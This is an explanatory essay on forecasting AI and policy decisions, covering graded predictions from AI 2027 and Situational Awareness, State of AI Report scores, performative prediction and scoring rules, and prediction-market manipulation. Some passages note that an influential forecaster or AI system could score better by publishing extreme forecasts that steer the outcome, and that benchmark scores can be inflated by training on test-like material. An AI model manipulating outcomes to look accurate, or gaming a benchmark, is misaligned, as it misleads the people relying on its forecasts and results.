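Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025 in the scenario *AI 2027* and found that its numerical forecasts were too high in some cases and too low in others. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the $18 billion forecast for OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional leading AI company. They judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace, but these were mainly about what AI systems could do and how people used them. The chapters on 2025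 contain few discretionary decisions to grade.

An independent review in April, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), covers 53 of the scenario's predictions and counts 27 as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. According to the review, most capability predictions are running late, while those on safety, security and governance are doing better. If decisions were harder to forecast, one would expect the opposite. But the review's leading example of a prediction that came true early is about capability: Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws. Dealings between the US Defense Department and AI companies, which the review also lists as ahead of schedule, are a better example of decisions. The review marks only four of the 53 predictions as "behind", which is hard to reconcile with its claim that most capability predictions are late.

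*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) supports the opposite conclusion. It reviews *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and finds that the essay's technology forecasts had mostly come true or were on track by 21 May 2026. For example, Aschenbrenner expected models to improve by spending much longer on each problem, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model a few months later. He also correctly predicted that electricity, not chips, would be the main limit on new data centres.

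The political forecasts did much worse. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to absorb the leading AI companies into a national project by 2027 or 2028, with trillions of dollars from Congress and a coalition of democracies. None of this had happened by May 2026, and export controls had loosened, although Aschenbrenner expected them to tighten. Dubach concludes that dated narratives work for processes that follow steady patterns, such as computing power and electricity use, but work poorly where elections and coalitions decide the outcome.

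This is the clearest published case for a gap, but it has two weaknesses. Aschenbrenner was recommending the national project as well as predicting it, and a government ignoring a recommendation isn't evidence that forecasting failed. Several deadlines also haven't passed yet. About three weeks after Dubach's cut-off date, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, which is far from nationalisation but is a step toward the government control Aschenbrenner described.

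Other reviewers disagree about where the essay went most wrong. *How did Leopold do?* (2026), an evaluation done largely by Anthropic's Claude, names revenue as the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had forecast $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the best figure in March was $60 billion. (Respondents to the AI Digest survey underestimated AI revenue.) *Situational Awareness* (2026), a two-year scorecard with the same title as the essay, instead picks the prediction that open-source models would fade. That outcome depends largely on whether companies choose to release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The scorecard leaves the prediction about the government project unresolved.

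### Sorting 69 graded predictions

The annual *State of AI Report* has the longest record of this kind. It publishes up to ten predictions a year and grades them a year later as hits, partial hits or misses. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018, a hit rate of 57% if a partial hit counts as half.

In their report, the forecasters say they predicted technology and the companies that build it better than they predicted governments and dealmakers. Their scores by topic, which cover the 59 predictions made up to 2024, only partly support this. They scored 38% on geopolitics but 67% on policy. Together, these two topics score 55% on ten predictions, compared with 60% on the other 49. The forecasters did badly on investment, scoring 38%, but they made only four predictions on that topic.

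Topic is again a poor guide to which predictions are about decisions and which are about trends, so the table sorts them one by one. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives the wording and verdict for all 69. The table counts a prediction as a decision if a company, government or other small body could decide the outcome by itself. Trend predictions are about quantities such as benchmark scores, market shares and total investment. Most of the rest are about research breakthroughs.

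| Type of prediction | Hits | Partial hits | Misses | Score with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions (30) | 13 | 8 | 9 | 57% |
| Trends (26) | 13 | 3 | 10 | 56% |
| Research results and others (13) | 7 | 2 | 4 | 62% |

The forecasters score almost the same on decisions as on trends. Some predictions could fit either category. For example, a prediction that some group would spend over $1 billion training one model could be about a trend in costs or about one company's choice. Moving a few such predictions to the other category changes the scores by only a few points.

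The grading matters more, because the authors graded their own predictions and gave partial hits to decisions more often than to other predictions. Counting only full hits, they were right on 43% of decisions and 51% of everything else. The standard error of that difference is about 12 points, so the data are consistent with decisions being anywhere from much harder to somewhat easier to predict.

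Many of the decisions were also easier to predict than a decision by one named company. The forecasters correctly predicted that at least one of five technology giants would invest over $1 billion in an advanced AI company, and that some large company outside that group would adopt privacy-preserving machine learning. If 50 companies each have an independent 3% chance of doing something, the chance that at least one does it is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78%. A forecaster can confidently predict that some company will do it without knowing which one.

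Some forecasts of both decisions and trends missed because of timing. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. They graded this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. The $1 billion training run also came too late to count.

### Is there a gap?

The 2022 forecasting tournament doesn't settle the question either, since nearly all of its resolved AI questions were about benchmarks. Together, these sources don't establish whether the same forecasters do worse on decisions than on trends. Most of the comparisons that seem to show a difference also vary something other than the type of question.

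Base rates alone could produce the difference between politics and economics in Lu's results, or hide a larger difference in the opposite direction. Question selection has a similar effect. People tend to write questions about a decision when the outcome is in doubt, and Metaculus points out that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will score worse than 0.207 on a question whose true probability is between 30% and 70%. A set of contested decisions will therefore look harder to forecast than a set of trend questions that includes some with nearly certain answers. People who publish annual predictions choose their own questions, and may choose bolder ones about politics than about technology, or the reverse.

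Whether a difference appears can also depend on how much time is left before the outcome. Between two days and a week before the deadline, the slope on Kalshi was 1.83 for politics and 1.04 for sports, so political prices were far worse calibrated. More than a month before the deadline, the slopes were nearly equal, at 1.73 for politics and 1.74 for sports. Comparing political contracts from the last week with sports contracts from months ahead would therefore hide most of the difference seen in the last week.

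Dubach's contrast between technology and politics is harder to explain by base rates, because Aschenbrenner made bold predictions about both. But these predictions all come from one person, and many follow from the same few assumptions. If the government had taken over the AI companies, for example, several of the political forecasts would have come true together.

### A matched test

Researchers could settle the question by pairing each decision with a trend question with the same deadline and starting probability. They would first use a fixed rule to list decisions that companies and governments might make in the coming year, so that nobody could pick only the interesting ones. They would then calculate each decision's starting probability from past cases.

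They would then choose a threshold for a trend so that a simple statistical model gives it the same probability. Suppose the baseline chance that a company releases a new flagship model within three months is 30%. At its earlier pace of 14 points a year, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise from November's 174 to 177.5 in three months. If past three-month forecasts missed by a standard deviation of 4 points, the score with a 30% chance of being passed is:

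177.5 + 0.52 × 4 ≈ 179.6

The paired question would be whether the top score will pass 179.6 by the same date. (The 4 points are made up, and 0.52 is used because a normally distributed value is more than 0.52 standard deviations above its mean about 30% of the time.) The same forecasters would answer both questions on the same days, with equal time and access to news. People who work for the companies and agencies involved would not take part.

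The researchers would compare the average Brier scores of the two sets. Because the baselines match within each pair, a difference could not come from one set having more long shots. They should also report miscalibration and information separately. A correction like the one for political prices would remove most of the gap if forecasts of decisions were merely too close to 50%, but the gap would remain if they contained less information.

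The baseline for a decision may be poor. If the researchers choose a bad reference class and put the chance of a release at 30% when any informed person would say 60%, forecasters will seem very skilled at predicting decisions simply because they ignored the baseline. Two teams could choose reference classes independently, and the researchers could drop the pairs on which the teams disagree widely. This would remove some of the unprecedented decisions that people most want to forecast, so those would need a separate analysis.

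The test would need to be fairly large. If scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 0.2, as they roughly did for o3, the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of about 0.28. Suppose the true gap is 0.05, such as an average score of 0.20 on decisions and 0.15 on trends. For that gap to equal two standard errors, the researchers need:

(2 × 0.28 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 125 pairs

The researchers would need about twice as many pairs to have a good chance of detecting the gap. The pairs must also be largely independent, because ten questions about one model release would count as little more than one. To find 250 independent pairs, the researchers would probably have to include questions about regulators, courts and legislatures.

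## How a forecast can change the decision it describes

The usual ways of scoring forecasts assume that a forecast does not affect the outcome. That assumption can fail for decisions, because the decision-maker may read the forecast, and so may opponents, investors and gamblers. A forecast's influence on the event it predicts, called reflexivity, can make a careful forecast wrong or a baseless one right. It can also give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs.

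The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" and defined it, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), as a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in a way that makes it true. In his main example, set in 1932, an imaginary solvent bank collapses because depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. By contrast, astronomers' predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not affect its orbit. In a footnote, Merton also describes the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy", now usually called self-defeating. A forecast of a traffic jam is self-defeating if it persuades enough drivers to stay at home.

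Merton points out that whoever predicted the bank's collapse will cite the collapse as proof that they were right, so a good Brier score can't show whether a forecast described an event or helped to cause it. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, proposes asking what would have happened if people had believed something else. Merton's bank would have survived, but a bank that was already insolvent would have failed anyway. A forecast of an 80% chance of a veto helped to cause the veto only if the governor might have signed the bill after a different forecast.

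### Forecasts that stay correct after publication

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people can react to a public forecast in ways that make it wrong. The economists Grunberg and Modigliani answered this argument in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), as did Herbert Simon in a paper the same year on how polls affect elections. Perdomo (2025) recounts both replies in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*.

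Let p be the published probability of an event, and f(p) the event's actual probability once people have reacted to p. A forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct after that reaction:

f(p) = p

The 1954 papers proved that a correct public forecast exists if f is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the published number never makes the actual probability jump. Their proofs used a theorem from topology, but a simple argument is enough for a single probability. The gap f(p) − p can't be negative when p is 0, because no probability is below 0, and it can't be positive when p is 1, because no probability is above 1. If f has no jumps, the gap must therefore be zero for some p from 0 to 1, and publishing that p gives a correct forecast.

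Suppose a bill's opponents lobby harder when it looks likely to pass, so that:

f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p

If forecasters publish 60%, the lobbying cuts the bill's actual chance to 30%. The self-consistent forecast solves p = 0.6 − 0.5p, which gives p = 40%. Forecasters could also find it by trial and error, each time publishing the chance that resulted from their last forecast. Their forecasts would be 60%, 30%, 45%, 37.5% and 41.25%, with each error half the size of the one before. If opponents' lobbying cut the bill's chance by more than one point for each point in the published forecast, the revisions would move further from the self-consistent forecast each time.

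Forecasters may not know enough to find this number. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that they would need to know how people react to the forecast and how far people will believe it. If only half of the opponents in the example pay attention, the reaction is half as strong, so f(p) = 0.6 − 0.25p and the self-consistent forecast is 48%. A forecaster who assumed that everyone was paying attention would publish 40%, and the bill's actual chance would be 50%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a general model of an economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist at all unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

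There can also be several self-consistent forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that publishes the probability of a bank run:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The newspaper will be right if it publishes 10%, 60% or 90%. If it starts at 30%, the actual chance becomes about 25%, and repeated revisions bring the forecast down to 10%. If it starts at 70%, the actual chance becomes about 72%, and repeated revisions bring the forecast up to 90%. The newspaper can't choose between the three accurate forecasts on accuracy alone, although the bank's depositors would strongly prefer 10%.

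According to Palacio-Vera, forecasts tend to be self-fulfilling among "trackers," who do what they expect others to do, and self-defeating among "hermits," who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy are hermits.

### A governor who wants to surprise people

The 1954 result doesn't apply if the reaction to the forecast has a jump. Suppose a governor wants to catch a bill's supporters off guard, and so vetoes it if the published chance of a veto is below 50% and signs it otherwise. The actual chance of a veto is then 100% after any forecast below 50% and 0% after any other forecast, so no published probability is correct.

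Every forecast misses by at least 50 points, so the best possible Brier score is 0.25, which comes from publishing exactly 50%. Even a public forecaster who knows the governor's rule perfectly can't score better than someone forecasting a coin toss. But someone who sees the published number and keeps their own forecast private can predict the decision with certainty.

A self-consistent forecast becomes possible again if the forecaster is unsure of the governor's threshold. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 20% and 60%. If the forecaster publishes a number p in that range, the governor vetoes if the threshold is higher than p, which has probability (0.6 − p) ÷ 0.4. This probability equals p when p is about 43%. The governor still follows a rigid rule, and the 43% correctly reflects the forecaster's uncertainty about the threshold.

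Perdomo proves that forecasters can also deal with jumps by publishing at random. In the original example, they could toss a coin for each bill to decide whether to publish 49% or 51%. The governor would veto every bill given 49% and sign every bill given 51%. Someone who grouped all forecasts near 50% would find that about half of these bills were vetoed, so the forecasts would look perfectly calibrated. But each forecast would score 0.26, slightly worse than a forecast of 50%. Perdomo likewise warns that forecasts can pass such tests while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

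### When the honest forecast scores worst

The Brier score rewards honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the event's probability. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, which McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956.

Suppose an AI company is trying to raise money, and investors are more willing to join if a well-known forecaster expects it to succeed:

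f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

The self-consistent forecast is 50%, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. The expected Brier score of any forecast is f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p², which gives:

| Published forecast | Actual chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The only honest forecast has the worst expected score. The forecaster scores better by publishing an extreme number, because this makes the outcome more certain. Since 0% and 100% score the same, the scoring rule gives the forecaster no reason to prefer either outcome.

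Extreme forecasts score best in this example because each one-point change in the published forecast moves the actual chance by more than half a point. Weaker influence leads to smaller distortions. If f(p) = 0.24 + 0.2p, the self-consistent forecast is 30%, but the best-scoring one is about 23%, which makes the actual chance about 29%. Misreporting improves the forecaster's score by only 0.003, and the forecaster would have to know f fairly well to do it on purpose.

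Computer scientists study such cases as "performative prediction", a framework that Perdomo and others introduced in 2020. They call a forecast performatively stable if no other forecast would score better on the outcomes it produces. They call it performatively optimal if it scores best when each forecast is judged on the outcomes it would itself produce. In the fundraising example, 50% is stable, while 0% and 100% are optimal.

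Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no strictly proper scoring rule removes the conflict in every case, even when only one self-consistent forecast exists. For yes-or-no questions where the forecaster's influence has a known limit, they found rules that make the best-scoring forecast as close to self-consistent as desired. But these rules are impractical, because the penalty for the same small error can be enormously larger near 67% than near 50%. No scoring rule can guarantee a nearly self-consistent forecast for questions with three or more outcomes, such as Manifold's three-way market on SB 1047. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

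In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that proper scoring rules can reward forecasters for manipulating the world, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this. Forecasters could instead publish the forecast that would be best if people kept reacting as they did to the previous one, then repeat the process with each new reaction. The revisions from 60% to 30% to 45% in the lobbying example work this way. Under suitable conditions, this process reaches a self-consistent forecast and does not reward forecasters for steering the outcome.

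The problem is probably small on most forecasting sites, because one participant has little control over the crowd's forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show in a model that market prices come close to self-consistent forecasts if each trader is small. A famous forecaster, or an AI system that millions of people consult, would have much more influence.

### How a forecast reaches a decision

A published probability can change a decision in at least four ways, which often pull in different directions.

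| Who reacts | Example | Likely effect of a higher published chance |
|---|---|---|
| The decider | A central bank prefers not to surprise traders | Makes the expected decision more likely |
| Opponents | Companies lobby against a bill once it seems likely to pass | Makes the bill less likely to pass |
| Investors | Lenders support a company they expect to succeed | Makes success more likely |
| Bettors | Someone does what they have bet on | Depends on which side they bet on |

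If traders are almost certain that the Federal Reserve will keep rates the same, officials who change them will shock the market. Officials therefore have some reason either to correct traders' expectations in advance or to go along with them. This is another reason for caution about traders' near-perfect record of predicting rate decisions.

The strength of these effects is uncertain even in elections, where researchers have studied them for decades. Voters may move toward the party that leads in the polls, which is called the bandwagon effect, or toward the one that trails, the underdog effect. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published studies disagree about how strong both effects are. Probabilities may have less influence than polls. In an experiment on a diverse national sample, researchers told some participants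 how many people supported a policy and told other participants how likely it was to pass. The levels of support changed participants' attitudes, but the probabilities had no effect. However, the experiment measured the opinions of ordinary people, and a legislator or investor who has to act may respond differently.

More people now see the probabilities from prediction markets. The Intercept's *Prediction Markets Have a Lock on the Midterms* (2026) reports that exchanges have signed deals with media companies such as CNN and CNBC, and that established news outlets have begun including market prices in their coverage.

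### Acting to make a bet pay

The clearest documented cases involve people who knew about a prediction market and could decide its outcome themselves. In October 2025 Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a call with investors by listing five terms: Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3. Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) reports that people had bet $84,000 on which words would come up. According to DL News, Armstrong said he wanted "to make sure we get those in before the end of the call".

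Armstrong had apparently learned what people were betting on and decided to join in, so the market caused the event. This shows that listing a question can change the answer, whatever the price. The case doesn't meet Biggs's strict definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy, which requires some of those involved to misunderstand why the prediction came true.

The CFTC found that George Santos, a former member of Congress, repeatedly traded a contract on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address, according to *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* by the law firm Akin Gump. An insider normally profits from knowing somebody else's decision, but Santos could also change his own decision to suit his bet. Akin Gump adds that some exchanges ban people from trading on events they can influence, even if they never use that influence.

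Regulators have since restricted mention markets, where people bet on what someone will say. Exchanges must affirm that their contracts are not "readily susceptible to manipulation". In August 2026 the CFTC was reviewing whether some mention markets meet this standard, and Kalshi removed those on sports broadcasts, according to NPR's *Feds probe 'mention markets' amid White House Kalshi controversy* (2026). In November, after an order from the CFTC, Kalshi also paused markets on what President Trump would say, according to CBS News' *Kalshi pauses Trump "mention markets" in response to CFTC order*.

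A manipulator may not need to change the event if the contract depends on news reports. During the 2026 World Cup final, a Fox sportscaster mistook Matt Damon for Brad Pitt, and several news organisations repeated the error. NPR reports that Kalshi followed its contract rules and settled the market as if Pitt had attended, so people who had bet that he wasn't there lost $287,866. The mistake was accidental, but someone with a large bet could try to plant a false report.

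To judge whether manipulation is likely, one can compare the possible winnings with the cost of changing the outcome:

Profit = number of contracts × ($1 − price paid) − cost of changing the outcome

Someone who bought 5,000 of Kalshi's pause contracts at 10 cents would gain $4,500 if a pause occurred. That is very little compared with the cost of stopping a major training run, and the market was too small for a much larger bet. Changing a product's name costs far less. Someone who bought 10,000 contracts on OpenAI using the name GPT-6, at their early price of 19 cents, would have gained $8,100. There is no sign that a bet influenced OpenAI's choice, but forecasters should trust market prices less for names, exact dates and wording than for costly decisions.

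### Do forecasts of an AI race cause one?

Critics suspect that publishing *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* helps to bring about what both forecast: very powerful AI within a few years, and a race between the United States and China to build it.

The claim combines two mechanisms. In the first, investors and researchers believe a forecast of early success and put more money and effort into AI, which then arrives sooner. The second resembles Merton's example of two nations that believe war is "inevitable". Each arms itself as a precaution, and the other sees this as a threat. With AI, American officials who expect China to race would spend more and accept greater risks, and Chinese officials would see this and do the same.

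Expecting a race doesn't always produce a lasting one. Suppose each country spends $4 billion a year on advanced AI plus half of what it expects the other to spend. If each expects the other to spend $8 billion, both will spend $8 billion, because 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 8. If a forecast convinces both that the other will spend $12 billion, each will spend $10 billion in the first year. If each then expects the other to repeat its latest spending, they will spend $9 billion in the second year, $8.5 billion in the third, and so on toward $8 billion. A single forecast could start a permanent race only if the countries reacted more strongly to each other's expected spending, or if there were a second stable level of spending, as in the bank run example. A temporary increase could still matter if it paid for discoveries or data centres that made powerful AI arrive sooner.

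Some evidence suggests that such writing has reached powerful people. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. In the same interview, he worried that China might not pause if the United States did. In November 2024, five months after *Situational Awareness* appeared, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, had got many people interested in the technology and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

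None of this shows how much the forecasts mattered. Vance had already said in a speech in February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* came out, that the AI future would be won by building, not by worrying about safety. The commission had been warning about China for two decades, so it might have made a similar recommendation anyway. Altman's remark is stronger evidence because it comes from a founder and concerns a particular decision, but it refers to years of argument about AI rather than to a dated forecast.

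A more general reply is that forecasters and decision-makers respond to the same information. When a new model does well, forecasters predict faster progress and companies raise their budgets. Higher spending will then follow the forecasts even if no executive has read them. Companies also see their own results before outsiders do, so a budget increase may reflect something that forecasters don't know yet. Applying Biggs's test here means asking what officials and companies would have done if they had seen the same technical results but read a different forecast.

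In *Powerless Predictions*, written a month after *AI 2027*, Leicht considers the suspicion of self-fulfilling prophecies well justified, but mainly complains that the forecasts have had too little effect on policy. Even groups close to the forecasters, who took advanced AI seriously, mostly left the predictions out of their plans. For example, they promoted rules based on the computing power used in training, although computing power was becoming a less precise measure of risk. This is some evidence against a large effect, since people who knew the forecasts well might be expected to act on them first. But officials may find the simple idea of a race easier to act on than a detailed timeline.

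The forecasts could also be self-defeating. If companies follow Lifland and colleagues' advice to slow down, powerful AI will arrive later than the dates in their latest forecast. Making the dates conditional on no deliberate slowdown avoids this problem. But companies that speed up after reading the forecast still meet that condition, and powerful AI could then arrive earlier than the forecast dates.

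### Benchmark forecasts as targets

Trend forecasts can influence events too. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year. Chipmakers later built shared plans around a slower version of this trend, known as Moore's law, so that suppliers would have the next generation of equipment ready in time. The forecast probably helped keep the trend going, although it couldn't have if the engineering had been impossible.

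An AI company might treat a forecast benchmark score as a goal, but companies already compete for the top score, so the forecast may add little. The top score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 fell well short of the prediction in *AI 2027*, so there is no sign that the prediction raised it. A forecast could matter more near a threshold. If people were betting in a prediction market on whether any model would pass 170 on the Epoch index, a company just below that score might pay for extra computing power on the test to pass it.

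Benchmarks can also become targets even if nobody forecasts them. If companies train their models on material similar to the test, scores may rise faster than the ability the test is meant to measure. A forecaster could then predict the score correctly and still be wrong about what the models can do.

### Measuring the effect

An accurate record can't reveal how much forecasts influence events, because self-consistent forecasts look accurate whether their influence is large or zero. Researchers would have to vary what people see. A forecasting site could collect probabilities for 400 coming decisions and publish a randomly chosen half. If events happened about half the time, a difference of ten percentage points between the two groups would equal two standard errors:

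2 × √(0.25 ÷ 200 + 0.25 ÷ 200) = 0.10

But the average difference could hide effects, because self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts might cancel each other out. Researchers should also compare questions with similar starting probabilities. If events with an 80% forecast happened more often when the site published it, and events with a 20% forecast happened less often, publication would be making the likelier outcome even more likely. Many decision-makers might never visit the site, so a stronger test would send the probabilities directly to the staff who prepare the decisions.

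Kalshi's pause on markets about Trump's words offers a natural experiment. Researchers could count how often Trump used words Kalshi had listed, before and after the pause, and compare those counts with counts for similar words it had never listed. A larger drop for the listed words would suggest that the markets had affected what he said. But Polymarket's overseas site also runs such markets, so the comparison might miss part of the effect.

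To test the AI race claim, researchers could give officials and company staff the same technical evidence, show a random half of them a forecast of very powerful AI by 2028, and then ask everyone about spending, safety rules and a pause. Because both groups would have the same evidence, any difference in their answers would come from the forecast. Biggs treats the effects found in such experiments as a minimum, since participants often distrust what researchers tell them.

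Experiments can't reproduce years of exposure to an idea, so historical records would also be useful. Researchers could compare drafts of budgets and policies from just before and just after a major forecast appeared. They would need to control for benchmark results released around the same time and for what the officials involved had already said about a race.

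## When a probability for a single decision is meaningful

In September 2024, traders put the chance that Governor Gavin Newsom would veto SB 1047 at 77%. Newsom could decide only once, so nobody could check the figure by repeating the decision and counting the vetoes. Economists and philosophers have disagreed for over a century about whether a probability for a single event means anything. The question matters to anyone planning around a decision, because they have to judge how much to rely on the forecast.

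### Knight, Keynes and radical uncertainty

*Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921) distinguishes three cases. A gambler can calculate the chance of rolling a six from the die itself. An insurer can't calculate the chance of a fire in a particular building this way, but can estimate it by counting past fires in similar buildings. A manufacturer considering enlarging a factory can do neither, because there are too few comparable cases. Knight called the gambler's and insurer's problems "risk" and the manufacturer's problem "uncertainty".

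Businesses can remove risk by pooling it. If 1% of buildings of a given type burn down each year, an insurer of 10,000 of them can expect about 100 fires and charge for them in advance. Knight thought most business decisions were too unusual to pool in this way.

But Knight also accepted that the manufacturer will form an estimate, and that for one isolated choice it makes no practical difference whether the chance is measurable. He described a way to test such estimates: group one person's judgments about all sorts of events, rather than grouping similar events, and see how often that person is right. Knight thought this worked only within narrow limits. Forecasting tournaments now do it on a large scale, so they test how narrow those limits are.

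Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, wrote that roulette was not uncertain in his sense and that the weather was only moderately so. But he saw "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" for a European war or the price of copper in twenty years. These examples include both a decision (war) and a trend (the copper price), so they don't support the view that only decisions are unpredictable. Several of his examples also lay decades ahead, so good three-month forecasts wouldn't refute him.

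Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, and the economist John Kay have revived the argument that giving every future event a number leads to "spurious precision". They call uncertainty "radical" if nobody can resolve it by looking something up or describe it with known probabilities, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Radical Uncertainty*, a summary of their book. Their example is Covid-19. People knew that pandemics were likely, but didn't know enough to put a probability on a virus emerging from Wuhan in December 2019. But a health ministry deciding how many masks to store needed only the chance of a serious pandemic anywhere in the next ten years, and past pandemics give a rough base rate for that.

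King and Kay often return to the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's house in Pakistan. President Obama's advisers gave estimates ranging from about 30% to 95% for the chance that bin Laden was there, as UnHerd's *The madness of Mervyn King's uncertainty* (2020) recounts. Obama said it was "50/50", which King and Kay don't read as a probability of 0.5. They praise him for deciding without trying to combine the numbers. But Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that nobody can logically support such a decision without believing that success is likely enough to justify the downsides. Obama therefore needed at least a rough idea of whether the chance was high enough, though he may not have needed an exact number.

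### Probabilities as bets

In the 1920s the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti independently gave the main reply to this kind of scepticism. They held that a probability describes how strongly a person believes something, so it doesn't require a set of similar events. Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, measured belief by the odds at which someone would accept a bet, and people can bet on a unique event as easily as on a die. If you would pay up to 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if a company pauses training, your probability of a pause is 60%.

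Ramsey also derived the laws of probability from rules for consistent choice. Someone who pays 60 cents for a bet on a pause and 50 cents for a bet against it spends $1.10 and gets back $1 either way. Bettors can avoid such certain losses only if their probabilities for the two outcomes add up to 100%.

Consistency is a weak requirement, since a person who says 5% for yes and 95% for no is as consistent as one who says 60% and 40%. Galavotti explains in *The notion of subjective probability in the works of Ramsey* how de Finetti's idea of exchangeability connects belief to evidence. You treat a series of yes-or-no events as exchangeable if you think the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability, so that yes-no-no is as likely as no-no-yes. Over a long exchangeable series, your forecasts should normally move toward the share of yeses you observe. Training pauses are probably not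 exchangeable, because companies change their rules after each one.

Scoring is a further check that works even for people who never bet, though a single score is little evidence of skill. The subjectivists therefore do give a meaning to a probability for a single decision, but a probability can clearly state someone's belief and still be useless for predicting the event.

### One decision, three base rates

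Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether OpenAI will stop a major training run for at least a week, for safety reasons, in the first three months of 2027. OpenAI made two such pauses in 2026, one in August and one that began in September. The forecaster can count them in at least three reference classes, and use the earlier formula for questions with a deadline:

| Reference class, up to early December 2026 | Pauses | Rate per month | Chance in three months |
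|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI since 1 August | 2 in 4 months | 0.50 | 78% |
| OpenAI since 1 January | 2 in 11 months | 0.18 | 42% |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepMind since 1 January | 2 in 44 company-months | 0.045 | 13% |

(The last row assumes that the other three companies made no such pauses.)

Each reference class has some merit. OpenAI's new procedures make pauses more likely, which is a reason to count only the recent months, but a count that starts just before the first pause will inevitably give a high rate. The widest class has the most data, but using it means assuming that four companies with different rules behave alike. If OpenAI pauses, the three forecasts have Brier scores of 0.05, 0.34 and 0.76, even though all three use the same two events.

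The difficulty of choosing which class of similar events to base a probability on is called the reference class problem. Knight recognised that people can always form a class if they define similarity loosely enough. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention the opposite point, that every event is unique in some way, so uniqueness alone can't rule out a probability. Narrowing the class doesn't solve the problem. Knight observed that if people in a group were exactly alike and in exactly the same circumstances, they would all die at the same moment. Every outcome in a perfectly narrow class would be certain, so any useful class has to ignore some differences, and the forecaster has to choose which.

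### The value of exact numbers

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean the odds were good. Friedman and colleagues begin with this case, then test whether numbers are more informative than such phrases.

The study used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions in the intelligence tournaments of 2011 to 2015. It divided the scale from 0% to 100% into a few equal categories, rounded each forecast to the middle of its category, and scored the rounded forecasts. With three categories, for example, both 70% and 95% became 83.3%. Using three categories imitates an analyst who can say only "low", "moderate" or "high", and using two imitates one who can say only "likely" or "unlikely".

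| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Increase with 7 categories | With 3 | With 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% | 6% | 15% |
| Trained teams | 0.136 | 3% | 18% | 49% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40% | 236% | 562% |
| Everyone | 0.153 | 2% | 12% | 31% |

Rounding reduced accuracy in every group, and the best forecasters lost the most. If the exact numbers had been false precision, rounding should not have reduced accuracy, and might even have improved it by making overconfident forecasts less extreme. A question's region and topic did little to predict whether precision would be useful.

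The percentages for superforecasters make the loss look larger than it was. If someone gives a 1% chance to an event that doesn't happen, the score is 0.0001. With seven categories, that forecast becomes about 7% and scores 0.005, which is about 50 times worse but still excellent. With two categories, the median increase for superforecasters was 142%, far below the average of 562%. The loss was also small when Friedman and colleagues used the seven phrases that US intelligence guidelines recommend, whose ranges are narrower near 0% and 100%. It averaged 0.7% for all forecasters and 6% for superforecasters. So the study is strong evidence against using two or three vague phrases, but much weaker evidence against a good seven-step scale.

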